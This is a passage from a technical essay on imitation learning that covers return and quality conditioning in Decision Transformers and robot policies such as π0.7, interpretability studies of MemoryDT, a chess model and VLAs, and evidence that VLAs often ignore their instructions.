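Near temperature 0, a prompt that identifies one demonstrator can undo the gain in skill without making the network simulate that demonstrator accurately. With a vague prompt, the network in this example plays perfectly. Suppose a more precise prompt makes it put all its weight on the first of the five players, who blunders 60% of the time in this position. The network will now blunder every time, which is worse than the player it is imitating. This happens whenever the first player has more than two thirds of the weight, because that player's blunder is then more probable than the best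 move. To get skill reliably, engineers have to add information about quality, either through labels that a prompt can ask for or through rewards.

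## Does asking for skill produce skill?

Reed and colleagues improved Gato's data by discarding poor episodes, along with anything done well in them. Skill conditioning keeps those episodes. Engineers label each recording by quality, train the network to imitate all of them with the label in the prompt, and prompt the policy with the good label when it runs. The result depends on what the label measures and whether any demonstrator in the data earned the good label.

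### The Decision Transformer

The method became well known in 2021 with the Decision Transformer. Like Gato, it is a transformer that learns to predict the actions in recorded trajectories. Each step of its input also contains an extra number, the reward still to come in that recording. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) writes this "return-to-go" as

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i$$

where r with the index i is the reward at step i, and T is the last step. A program can add up these rewards for a finished recording. When the policy runs, nobody knows the future rewards, so the engineer types in a target instead. If the target is 90 points and the policy scores 10, the program lowers the target to 80 and continues.

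The loss is still the imitation loss, and the target is simply part of the prompt. Bayes' rule gives its effect on an ideal imitator. Write g for the requested return:

$$\pi(a \mid o, g) = \pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid o)\;\frac{p(g \mid o, a)}{p(g \mid o)}$$

The imitator starts from the demonstrators' mixture and favours the actions that, in the recordings, made the return g more likely.

Suppose a task consists of five choices between left and right, only one sequence earns a reward, and the demonstrators choose at random. They succeed on average once in 32 attempts. Every rewarded recording contains the same five choices, so an imitator asked for the reward makes those choices and succeeds every time, although none of the demonstrators had any skill. "Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling" gives a similar illustration, in which a network trained only on random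 walks between connected points found the shortest routes when asked for the highest returns.

According to *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026), such a network ideally represents a family of policies, one for each return a user might request. Requesting a low score should then produce poor play as reliably as requesting a high score produces good play. A network that did this would be closer to a simulator, as janus describes it, than to an agent trained to win.

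Choosing the target is awkward when one network plays many games, because a good score in one game may be a terrible score in another. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, trained on recordings of many Atari games, avoids this by also predicting the return. A program then shifts that prediction towards the returns an expert would get:

$$p(R \mid \text{expert}, h) \propto p_\theta(R \mid h)\; e^{\kappa R}$$

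Here h is the history of the game, and κ sets how much extra weight high returns get. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the network assigns a probability of 70% to a return of 0.1, 25% to 0.5 and 5% to 1. With κ at 10, the return of 1 gets 97% of the weight. A return with zero probability still gets no weight, so the program never uses it as a target. The designers found this reweighting necessary for expert-level play because their data included poor games. They also blocked the least likely actions, which removes some errors, as a low temperature does.

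### The dispute over random data

In *Simulators*, janus called the Decision Transformer a "supreme counterexample" to the idea that imitators can't surpass their demonstrators. According to the essay, it achieved the best results in offline reinforcement learning (learning from fixed recordings) despite training on random trajectories.

*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) had studied methods of this kind, and a commenter who appears to have co-written it replied that the claim was false. The original work used random data only in a toy example. When the commenter's team trained a Decision Transformer on random movements of simulated running and hopping bodies, the model reached about 4% of the performance it achieved with data that included expert runs.

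Janus had also cited the Multi-Game version as evidence that models like GPT match the best results in games, where reinforcement learning had traditionally led. The commenter pointed out that a reinforcement learning method trained on one Atari game at a time had beaten the Multi-Game version, and that the latter's designers had never claimed otherwise. The reply to the comment included a promise to correct the essay.

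The five-choice example shows how the toy result and the 4% can both be right. With five choices, 10,000 random recordings contain about 300 successes to imitate. With 50 choices, only about one random attempt in 10¹⁵ succeeds, so no realistic dataset contains any. Similarly, a body that moves at random will almost never run even a short distance, so a policy asked for a high return has no successful runs to imitate.

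Janus's broader point still holds, because an imitator can do much better than the average demonstrator if the data include some good attempts. But the result on random data shows that asking for skill cannot replace recordings of skilled behavior. Emmons and colleagues found that methods that learn the value of each situation did comparatively well on the same random data, so the data contained useful information that the Decision Transformer did not extract.

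### Lucky throws

Return conditioning can also make a policy copy choices that succeeded by luck rather than skill. Suppose a robot can place an object in a bin, which always earns 6 points, or throw it, which earns 10 points the one time in five that it lands and nothing otherwise. Demonstrators who choose each method half the time average 4 points. If the engineer asks for 10, an ideal imitator always throws, because every recording with 10 points contains a throw. It then averages 2 points, half the demonstrators' average. If the engineer had asked for 6, it would have earned 6 every time.

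*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) identifies this as a reason why Decision Transformers and similar methods fail in random environments, where nobody had tested them thoroughly before. A larger network would make the same choice because it would correctly predict that someone who scored 10 must have thrown the object. A related error occurs in the card game of Douglas and colleagues, but it arises because the network mispredicts its own later moves, not because of randomness in the environment.

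Engineers can avoid the problem by labelling each action with the average result of similar actions. Throwing would then be labelled 2 and placing 6, so asking for the best label would select placing. An action's advantage works this way, measuring how much better the action is expected to turn out than the policy's average action in the same situation. Here it is −2 for throwing and +2 for placing.

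### Joining good parts of different recordings

The other well-known limit concerns recordings that are each only partly good. Suppose one person walks from home to the town square and then to the park, and earns nothing. Another walks from the station to the square and then to a shop, and earns 1 point. The best route from home goes through the square to the shop, but no recording shows it. Nobody who started at home earned a point, so a request for 1 point from home matches no data.

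A method that learns the value of each place can handle this. It learns from the second recording that the square leads to a reward, and then from the first that home leads to the square. A return-conditioned network never does this calculation. Memory can make the problem worse. A network that sees only its current position might continue to the shop once it reached the square, but one that remembers starting at home has only seen people who started there go to the park.

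The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this failure to stitch trajectories together "the central limitation" of Decision Transformers and covers several variants designed to overcome it. But the severity depends on the label. Emmons and colleagues tested a network that controlled a simulated four-legged robot in mazes that other researchers had built to require stitching. Given the goal's location instead of a return, the network outperformed all the value-based methods in their comparison.

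A location is an easier label to learn from, because every place a recording passes through can serve as a goal for the steps before it. The network can then learn how to reach the square from the walk from home to the park, even though that walk earned no reward. It still has to generalise to pairs of places that no single recording connects. The engineer must also know where the reward is, whereas a value-based method can discover this from the recorded rewards.

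In the same experiments, networks that predicted unseen recordings better tended to perform better on simulated kitchen tasks, but the relationship was too weak to choose the best settings from prediction alone. Emmons and colleagues also found that larger networks often did better, which they attribute to the need to represent poor policies as well as good ones.

### Labels for speed, quality and mistakes

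π0.7 brought skill conditioning to a large robot policy. Physical Intelligence, the company where Ai and colleagues developed it, announced the model in April 2026. It has about 5 billion parameters, roughly four times as many as Gato. Its training data include careful human demonstrations and clumsy ones, failed attempts, takeovers by people, and many runs by the company's earlier policies. Some of these runs came from π*0.6, which the company had trained with reinforcement learning to become a specialist at particular tasks.

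No program added up a return for these episodes. Ai and colleagues relied instead on the speed, quality and mistake labels mentioned earlier:

| Label | What it records | What the engineers request |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Length of the episode, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps | A length shorter than about 85% of the recorded episodes of that task |
| Quality | A person's score for the whole episode, from 1 to 5 | 5 |
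| Mistake | Whether the robot made an error in this part of the episode, such as a failed grasp | No mistake |

Most of the robots take 50 steps a second, so the speed label distinguishes episodes that differ by about ten seconds. A robot that works slowly but cleanly can score well on quality and poorly on speed, a difference that a single return would have hidden. The mistake label separates a failed grasp from the recovery that follows it, so asking for no mistakes need not remove the recovery.

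During training, the team removed all three labels from 15% of the examples and sometimes removed just one, so the policy works with any combination of them. Removing all three also trains the policy to make the unlabelled predictions that classifier-free guidance requires to exaggerate a label's effect.

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with the π*0.6 specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building cardboard boxes. The single general policy matched the specialists' success rates. It also completed more successful attempts per hour at building boxes and at folding button-up shirts, the hardest laundry item.

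The training data included the specialists' own runs, so this doesn't show that labels can replace reinforcement learning. Ai and colleagues describe the result as distilling the specialists' experience into one model. When they removed every run recorded during policy evaluations, performance fell on all the specialist tasks, just as it did without the labels. Reinforcement learning had produced much of the good behaviour, and the labels helped the general policy separate it from the rest.

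The higher speed is still interesting, since a plain imitator of a specialist should work at the specialist's usual pace. The speed label could explain this simply. If a specialist takes between one and two minutes to build a box, asking for a short episode selects the faster runs. Ai and colleagues suggest that failures and clumsy attempts also contribute, because they show the policy a wider range of situations and so make it more robust.

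They tested the value of poor data more directly with human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained policies with and without labels on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. The policies with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell. Without labels, adding the poorer demonstrations could make the policy worse. This is good evidence that labels let a policy learn from demonstrations that would otherwise harm it, and in this test using labels worked better than keeping only the best demonstrations.

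### How much does the label contribute?

Two studies from October 2026 found smaller or less consistent benefits. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained three VLAs on 5,000 human demonstrations in simulation, then fine-tuned each on 354 demonstrations of 24 other tasks. A program scored the quality of each demonstration by how consistently it progressed towards its goal, then sorted the demonstrations into five equal groups, labelled 1 to 5. Its scores correlated only moderately with human judgements (about 0.5).

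The main comparison gave the labels a small lead in all three models, but repeated training runs varied widely:

| Model | Success with plain imitation | Success with quality labels | Average relative change over three training runs, with standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | +3.9% ± 5.8 |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | +23.4% ± 45.4 |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | +5.6% ± 5.4 |

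Labels helped in six of the nine training runs, made no difference in one and hurt in two. SmolVLA's first result was a relative gain of 74%, but that is fewer than four extra successes per hundred attempts. For X-VLA, discarding the worse half of the data beat labelling in all four settings that Yan and colleagues compared.

They also tested whether asking for a 5 when running the policy affected its performance. X-VLA performed better without the request in all three training runs, and SmolVLA performed better with it in only one of three. Any benefit from the labels therefore seems to come mainly from training with them. The experiment may understate the effect of the request, because the team gave every demonstration a 5 during the final fine-tuning, regardless of quality.

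On a real robot, training on simulated demonstrations raised the success rate from 9.6% to 31.7% without labels and to 32.5% with them. Adding the labels produced two more successes in 240 attempts.

A policy can also largely ignore its label. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied advantage conditioning, which labels each moment "positive" or "negative" according to how promising the action is. Their classifier compares each moment with one 50 frames earlier to detect clear progress on the task, so the label measures progress more than advantage in the strict sense. They trained policies on 100 clean demonstrations and 100 in which the operator deliberately fumbled and then recovered.

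The first robot had to stack three bowls and the second had to hang a key on a hook. Without labels, policies trained on all 200 demonstrations succeeded in 50% of attempts at the bowls and 3% at the key. Adding the label to the written instruction raised these figures to 70% and 40%. The team then used the same label to directly adjust the calculation at every layer of the part of the network that generates movements, and success rose to 90% and 56.7%. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts, so the size of the second improvement is uncertain.

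To see why the route mattered, Wang and colleagues held the observation fixed, changed only the label and recorded how the predicted movement changed. They summarised the result as

$$S = \frac{B}{B + W}$$

where B measures how far apart the labels' average effects are, and W measures how much each label's effect varies from one situation to another. A label that the policy ignores, or that pushes its movements in no consistent direction, gives a value near 0. The score was higher when the label went directly into the movement network than when it appeared in the written instruction. Versions with higher scores generally succeeded more often, too.

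The same route also helped with a label unrelated to skill. One policy, trained on three tasks with written instructions, never managed to unscrew a bottle cap or hang a key. When the team also fed the name of the task into the movement network, success rose to 73% for the cap and 50% for the key. The instruction had already named the task, so the policy had the information but hadn't used it effectively. Codevilla and colleagues had met the same problem with driving commands in 2017.

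Wang and colleagues also compared labelling with filtering, using a robot that had to open a wardrobe door. Plain imitation of all the data succeeded in 34% of attempts. Discarding the moments that the classifier marked as negative raised this to 76%, and keeping them with a label raised it to 86%, a difference of five successes in 50 attempts. Successful attempts took 43 seconds on average with labels and 50 with filtering. The discarded moments made up only 5.7% of the data, so most of the improvement came from no longer imitating a small number of bad actions as if they were good. Dividing the labels into three or four grades brought no further gain.

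These results and the laundry experiment support skill conditioning as a way to use mixed data, but they are much weaker evidence that a higher number in the prompt reliably makes a policy better.

### Working faster than the demonstrators

People who steer robots by remote control often move slowly to avoid mistakes, so the speed the engineer wants may not appear anywhere in the data, in which case a speed label can't select it. Engineers can change the recordings instead, as *VOLT* does (Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues, 2026).

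VOLT keeps every second or every fourth step of a demonstration and trains the policy to move straight from one remaining position to the next. The edited recording resembles a demonstration by a faster person. Speeding up the whole demonstration this way lowers the success rate, because some movements need precision. VOLT therefore uses a vision-language model to identify from the video which parts should stay at their original speed. For example, a robot should carry a full cup of water at the original pace but can reach for an empty cup more quickly. Policies trained on the edited recordings worked up to 2.57 times as fast as ordinary cloned policies, with similar success rates.

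Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues also tried training on the original recordings and skipping some of the predicted actions when the robot ran, but this worked less well. The robot sometimes skipped a necessary step, such as lining up the gripper behind a cup before pushing it. The scene also changed more between camera images than it had during training, which put the policy in unfamiliar situations. Editing the data avoids this mismatch, at least until the robot's motors can no longer keep up.

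A policy trained on demonstrations that engineers have altered can imitate them accurately, even though nobody performed the behaviour they show. Its speed comes from those alterations, not from the prompt.

### Whom does a "perfect" label select?

Prompting for a top score usually makes the policy imitate a blend of demonstrators in their top-scoring episodes. As with other prompts, an ideal imitator weights each demonstrator by their share of the recordings times how well they fit the prompt, which here is the fraction of their episodes that scored 5. Suppose operator A scores 5 in 60% of episodes and operator B in 10%. If they supplied equal numbers of episodes, A gets 86% of the weight. If B supplied 90% of the episodes, A gets only 40%, and the imitator mostly copies B's rare successes.

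If only one demonstrator earned the top score, the label can select that demonstrator, but the policy then imitates only their best episodes. π0.7's best recordings of making espresso may have come largely from the π*0.6 specialist. If so, asking for the top score makes π0.7 imitate another network rather than a person.

Labeling short segments can lead a policy to produce a complete run that no demonstrator ever performed. Suppose an operator has a 5% chance of making a mistake in each segment, independently of the others. The operator will complete a 20-segment task without a mistake in 36% of attempts, but a 100-segment task in only 0.6%. A policy that receives the "no mistake" label at every moment can still try to imitate the clean version of each segment. The complete run might then be new even though the data contains an example of every part.

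If no recording earned the requested return, both probabilities in the Decision Transformer's formula are zero, so the formula is undefined. The policy's behaviour then depends on how the network generalises. Even so, according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, engineers generally set the initial target above the highest return theoretically possible, because doing so tends to produce better play.

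This kind of extrapolation doesn't always help. Decision Transformer uses expert-level returns as the target for most simulated tasks, but it got better results for a running cheetah with a target of half that level. The cheetah recordings had lower returns, relative to an expert's, than the other datasets did. π0.7 is asked only for a pace that some demonstrators had reached, but classifier-free guidance can push its movements beyond what the labelled demonstrators usually did.

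π0.7 does sometimes behave in ways that its demonstrators did not. Ai and colleagues had it fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which they had no laundry data. People who demonstrated the task on a smaller robot often tilted the gripper, but π0.7 approached the cloth vertically, which suits the larger arms. It succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, using those arms to fold shirts for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%. The policy also had generated images of what each step should achieve, which improved its performance, so the quality label can't take sole credit.

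Asking for top quality was not enough when the policy lacked the skill. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task they had never recorded. They later searched the data and found two episodes in which a robot handled an air fryer's basket, plus some footage from another laboratory's dataset. Given only the instruction, the policy completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person told it what to do step by step, although the prompt specified quality 5 in both cases.

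## What have researchers found inside these networks?

An ideal imitator estimates which demonstrator is acting and updates the estimate after every action. A trained network might do something similar, or might reach nearly the same predictions without representing demonstrators at all. Researchers often can't tell which from behaviour alone, so they also examine the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. They can try to read a property such as the demonstrator's skill from these numbers, and they can change the numbers to see what the policy does differently.

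### A network trained on two versions of one agent

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* describes MemoryDT, a small three-layer Decision Transformer that Bloom built for this kind of study. In its grid-based task, the agent sees a key or a ball at the start, walks down a corridor, and then chooses between a key on one side and a ball on the other. It earns a reward for reaching the object that matches the first one.

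To produce the data, Bloom trained an agent on this task with reinforcement learning and recorded 24,000 episodes. The agent acted at temperature 1 in a third of them and at temperature 5 in the rest, where its choices were much more erratic. The data therefore contain a competent demonstrator and a noisy version of it.

Given a target return of 0.90, MemoryDT walks to the end of the corridor and turns towards the matching object. Given a target of 0, it walks just as far but turns the other way, and it spreads its probability over more actions, including some that are useless here, such as "drop". In one layout, MemoryDT turns round to look at the first object again before choosing when the target return is high. But with a target of 0 in that layout, it turns towards the wrong object 88% of the time, so it apparently didn't need to look back to tell which object matched.

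When Bloom steered MemoryDT off its usual route by hand, it seemed to start imitating the noisier agent. Bayes' rule predicts such a shift. Suppose that at temperature 1 the agent takes the usual action 99% of the time and divides the other 1% equally among six alternatives. At temperature 5, the usual action falls to 37% and each alternative rises to about 10%. After four usual actions, an ideal imitator assigns a probability of 4% to the noisy version. One odd action then raises that probability to 72%.

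But MemoryDT could behave this way without tracking which agent is acting. Most recordings from unusual positions presumably came from the noisy version, so a network that had learned only what usually happens in each position would also predict erratic actions there. A researcher could separate the two explanations by placing the network in the same position after an orderly history and after an erratic one. Bloom noticed that parts of the network drew on earlier actions and suspected that this might help it identify which agent it was imitating, but had not yet explained the mechanism.

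The follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, explains a different part of the network. Bloom and Jay Bailey found a direction that separates keys from balls in the numbers the network uses to represent an observation. A direction is a fixed list of numbers that researchers can add to the network's own in larger or smaller amounts. They predicted that they could fool the network by adding two imaginary balls to a first observation that contained a key, or two keys if it contained a ball. In most cases, this shifted the network's preference between left and right by 80% to 90% as much as actually swapping the object did. Changing the numbers along the direction had a very similar effect.

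This is good evidence that MemoryDT uses the direction to choose where to go, although in one layout reversing the direction did not reverse the choice. But the direction represents the object the agent saw, not which version of the agent is acting. Bloom and Bailey left studying the effect of the requested return to later work.

### Player skill in a chess model

The clearest evidence that an imitator represents something about its demonstrators comes from chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million Lichess games. Like the chess models that outplayed the players in their training data, these transformers learned from written game records. They did not see the players' ratings.

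Karvonen then trained linear probes to read the ratings from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it can do little calculation of its own. The probes used activations from turns 25 to 35 to classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. The best probe on the larger, 16-layer model was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on the same network with random weights reached 69.3%, because even an untrained network passes on some information about the moves. The 21.2-point difference is therefore a better measure of what training added than the 90.5% alone.

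A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To find out, Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak ones. The result is a skill direction v, which Karvonen added to the activations x as the model played:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

A positive α should make the model play like a stronger player, and a negative α like a weaker one. The opponent was Stockfish at its lowest level, which plays at a rating of around 1300. The larger model scored as follows over 5,000 games in each condition, with a draw counting as half a win:

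| Starting position | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The drop from subtracting skill is weak evidence by itself, since almost any damage to a network makes it play worse, though Karvonen found that the model still made legal moves more than 98% of the time. The improvement after random moves is more informative, because random damage would be unlikely to make a model win 2.6 times as often.

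Karvonen's explanation is that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between weak players, so the model predicts weak moves. The probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. However, the probe had to choose between two labels even for games unlike any it was trained on, so that figure would be weak evidence without the intervention. Together, the probe and intervention results suggest that the model could find better moves in these positions but predicted that the players wouldn't. Bloom suspected a similar shift in MemoryDT but had not traced it to anything inside the network.

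Adding the skill direction helped much less from the normal starting position. Karvonen suggests this is because the players in the data, whose average rating was 1690, were already better than the model, so the model's own ability limited its play more than its estimate of their skill did. The skill direction describes a large group of players and doesn't identify any one of them.

### Habits in robot policies

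Researchers have tried similar methods on VLAs since 2025. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used the fact that VLAs are built from models that produce text. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed vector to the activations, which makes some words more likely than others. The researchers picked groups of neurons associated with words such as "slow" or "fast" and held them at a chosen level while the policy ran. In simulation, the "fast" neurons made the robot's hand move 28% further on average than the "slow" ones.

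Their test on a real arm is more relevant to demonstrators. They recorded 75 demonstrations of moving a toy penguin into a basket, lifting it higher in some than in others, and 120 of moving a toy seal at different speeds. The instructions didn't mention these differences. After training on this data, the policy lifted the penguin lowest when the researchers activated the "low" neurons, and it predicted the smallest movements when they activated the "slow" ones. Adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction had less effect. Activating the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the policy's usual movements were already high and fast. With ten runs per condition, this is modest evidence that activating particular neurons can select a habit that nobody had labelled.

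Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, obtained larger effects. They first trained linear probes on four VLAs and could read the position of the robot's hand very accurately. The upcoming action was harder to read, especially in policies trained on real robots. To steer a policy, they calculate the smallest change u to the activations x that raises the probe's reading to a target value:

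$$u = (\xi_{\min} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}, \qquad \hat\xi = w \cdot x + b$$

Here w and b are the probe's weights and constant, ξ̂ is its current reading, and ξ_min is the target. Adding u always moves the reading to the target but may not change what the robot does, so the researchers tested the effect on behaviour separately.

Researchers asked π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, to pick up a mug full of coffee. Without intervention, it held the mug by the handle in 14% of 50 runs and otherwise by the rim, with a finger in the coffee. Asking for the handle in the instruction raised this to 46%, and changing the policy's activations raised it to 74%. When a banana and a metal fork lay next to a blender, the policy chose the banana in 52% of runs, and in all 50 runs after its activations were changed.

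In each case the policy already showed the preferred behavior some of the time, so the change made that behavior more common, much as a good label does. This would fit a shift in the weight given to different demonstrators, but it would also fit a policy trained on one person who sometimes took the handle and sometimes the rim. Buurmeijer and colleagues measured grasps and choices of object, which do not distinguish these explanations.

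In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features without choosing in advance which properties to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents from when it is active. Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand for each of two datasets and used them to train a classifier that sorts the rest into general and memorised features. A memorised feature is active mainly in one recorded episode or scene.

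Most features were memorised. In the part of π0.5 that handles images and text, the share was 97% after fine-tuning on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and 89% after fine-tuning on DROID, a more varied collection of real robot recordings. The figures depend heavily on the 30 examples, so the difference between datasets is more reliable than either share. One person's habits should show up across many episodes and scenes, so many of these features seem to represent something much narrower than a demonstrator.

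The researchers also tested two general features by activating them as the robot worked. One is normally active when the hand is above an object, just before a grasp. Turning it up made the robot hover over the object without picking it up. The other is normally active while the robot carries something, and turning it up made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. But many features with equally clear meanings had little or no predictable effect on behaviour, so a researcher who interpreted these features without testing them could easily have concluded, wrongly, that they controlled the robot.

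Researchers have also looked for a robot equivalent of the chess skill direction. *RoboIRS* (2026) steers π0.5 using internal differences between its successful and failed runs on 15 simulated tasks, which the policy completes about 10% to 85% of the time. The runs are the policy's own, so the differences may reflect something other than a demonstrator's skill, such as how hard the object was to reach.

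### Tasks, places and goals

Changing an activation can alter behaviour in the expected way even when researchers have misunderstood what the activation represents. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) gives an example from π0, the first model in the same series. The researchers put a carton of orange juice where a wine bottle had stood in the demonstrations, and moved the bottle to another place within reach. When they gave the policy the instruction for the wine bottle, along with activations recorded for that task, it reached for the juice instead of the bottle. The activations evidently represented the place where the bottle used to be, though without this test they would have seemed to represent the bottle itself.

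Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran the largest test of this kind, with five VLAs. They recorded a policy's activations during one task and wrote them into the same policy while it faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 such episodes, π0.5's movements resembled the recorded task more than the new one. The effect was much weaker in two of the other models, at 52% and 57%.

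On a real arm, adding activations recorded during one task made π0.5 switch to that task from another in all 26 runs with one pair of tasks, and in 18 of 26 when the researchers swapped the two. Random changes of the same size caused a switch in only one of 48 runs. The researchers then moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the object's old position, where it closed on nothing or picked up another block if one was there. Without the added activations, it went to the new position.

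Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations encode a movement tied to fixed coordinates. But in π0.5, at every step, they overwrote the activations in the last two layers of the part that generates movements. Activations that late may contain an almost finished movement, which would explain why inserting them replays it. A more abstract representation of the task could still exist earlier in the network.

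In four of five models, researchers could leave the instruction blank and still get the policy to choose the right task by editing the part that processes images and text. Random edits and edits for the wrong task didn't work.

The same study shows that reading activations without changing them can be misleading, because differences between instructions showed up in the networks' activations but often had little effect on their behavior. In every model, probes could identify the type of instruction, such as correct, blank or negated, with more than 99% accuracy. Yet on one set of tasks, a model called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time with a blank instruction and 100% with the correct one. When π0.5 was instructed not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

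A representation that controls which task a robot performs may not be a goal. MemoryDT's key-or-ball direction determines where the agent goes, but a network that had only learned "turn left after a key in this layout" would respond to the same edit. π0.5 normally reaches for a block that someone has moved, but an accurate imitator would do the same, because the demonstrators also reached for blocks in different places. A stronger test would block the usual route in a way that no demonstrator had faced and check whether the policy finds another route to the same result. This is closer to what formal tests of agency measure.

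## What does the network do whatever the prompt says?

If a policy is a simulator and the prompt selects the behaviour, changing the prompt should change the behaviour. VLAs often fail this test. In one experiment described earlier, π0.5 was told not to do a task and did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, the set of simulated household tasks. It has four suites of ten tasks, and researchers normally test a policy on the same tasks it trained on. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, deleted the instructions and measured how often three policies still completed the task:

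| Policy | Success with instructions | Success without instructions | Success without instructions, Goal suite only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

These results are consistent with the simulator view. If every recording from a scene shows the same task, a perfect imitator will do that task even without an instruction. All ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so a policy that guessed the task, or always did the same one, would succeed about 10% of the time.

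Instructions that conflict with a scene's trained task are a harder test. Fang and colleagues kept the LIBERO scenes but asked for different tasks that were possible there. π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of runs and instead completed the task it had trained on in that scene in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT's figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. Lack of skill explains only part of these failures, because in one group of scenes, removing the object used in the trained task doubled the three policies' average success at the new tasks, from 20% to 40%.

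Policies on real robots also usually go for the original object when the prompt names a different one. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested this with requested objects that were visible and within reach. In simulation, four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. On a real arm, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and the requested one in 10.8%. GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, went for the original object in 94.2% of trials and the requested one in 4.2%.

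### Words that trigger movements

The instruction's wording has some effect on the policies. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that a string of random letters left a policy's movements almost unchanged, but Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5's success on LIBERO's Object suite fell from 98% to 65% when they replaced the instruction with a random sentence. They could also read the requested object from the network's activations almost perfectly. This is weak evidence of understanding, because they read it at the positions of the instruction's words, where the object's name was part of the input.

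*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how instructions affect where a robot reaches by recording where the gripper first closed. When the instruction named a different object in a familiar scene, OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies went to the place used in that scene's original task. π0, π0.5 and a third related model did respond to the new instruction, but they mostly went to where the requested object had stood in its own training recordings, even though it was now somewhere else.

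*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes similar behaviour in GR00T N1.6. In a test where guessing would succeed 50% of the time, the model followed every instruction that named a position but only 5% of those that named a colour. The word "red" made the model move down, wherever the red object was.

π0.5 does have some ability to find a moved object. Its instruction can reach the part of the network that generates movements by two routes: directly, or through the image, where the object's name helps to pick out the matching part of the picture. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn over 200 runs with moved objects. The unmodified policy reached the object 29 times. Without the route through the image it never did, and without the direct route it did so 64 times. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route hardly mattered,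 and the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs.

The two routes give the same result as long as every object stays in its usual place. When an object moves, the network usually acts on the memorised place. Zhang and colleagues then intervened while the policy ran, strengthening the effect of the route through the image and removing that of the direct route. On moved objects in the Object suite, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining. The method did not help with the barbecue sauce, which the network seemed unable to pick out by name.

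### Why training rewards the shortcut

A recording may contain hundreds of camera images and only one instruction. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, explain why a network trained on such data can do well without reading the instruction. Write H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in the same units as the loss. For an observation o, a prompt c and an action a,

$$0 \le H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid o, c) \le H(c \mid o)$$

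The middle term is the most the prompt can lower the average loss. It can't exceed the term on the right, which is how uncertain the instruction is given the picture. Suppose 95% of the recordings from one kitchen show someone opening a drawer and 5% show someone closing it. The instruction can then lower the loss by at most 0.2 per step, compared with 0.7 if the two tasks were equally common. In practice the reduction will usually be smaller, because the picture shows which task is under way once the arm has started moving.

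*LangForce* (2026) illustrates how little instructions can add to a policy's success rate. Across 24 simulated tasks, a policy trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

Xu and colleagues argue that the problem is worst in VLAs whose movement generator starts from random weights. The generator first learns the easy rule from picture to action, and the resulting training signals also damage the language abilities of the image-and-text model it is attached to. Their remedy, APT, trains in two stages. The movement generator first learns from pictures and actions alone, while the image-and-text model stays fixed. The researchers then add the instructions and train everything together. By then the network has learned what it can from the pictures, so using the words is the main way left to lower the loss.

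They compared the same network with and without the first stage on a simulated task of picking up one of several objects and placing it in a container:

| Test | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 88% | 98% |
| Unfamiliar containers | 66% | 92% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 56% | 84% |
| Unfamiliar objects and surroundings | 34% | 58% |

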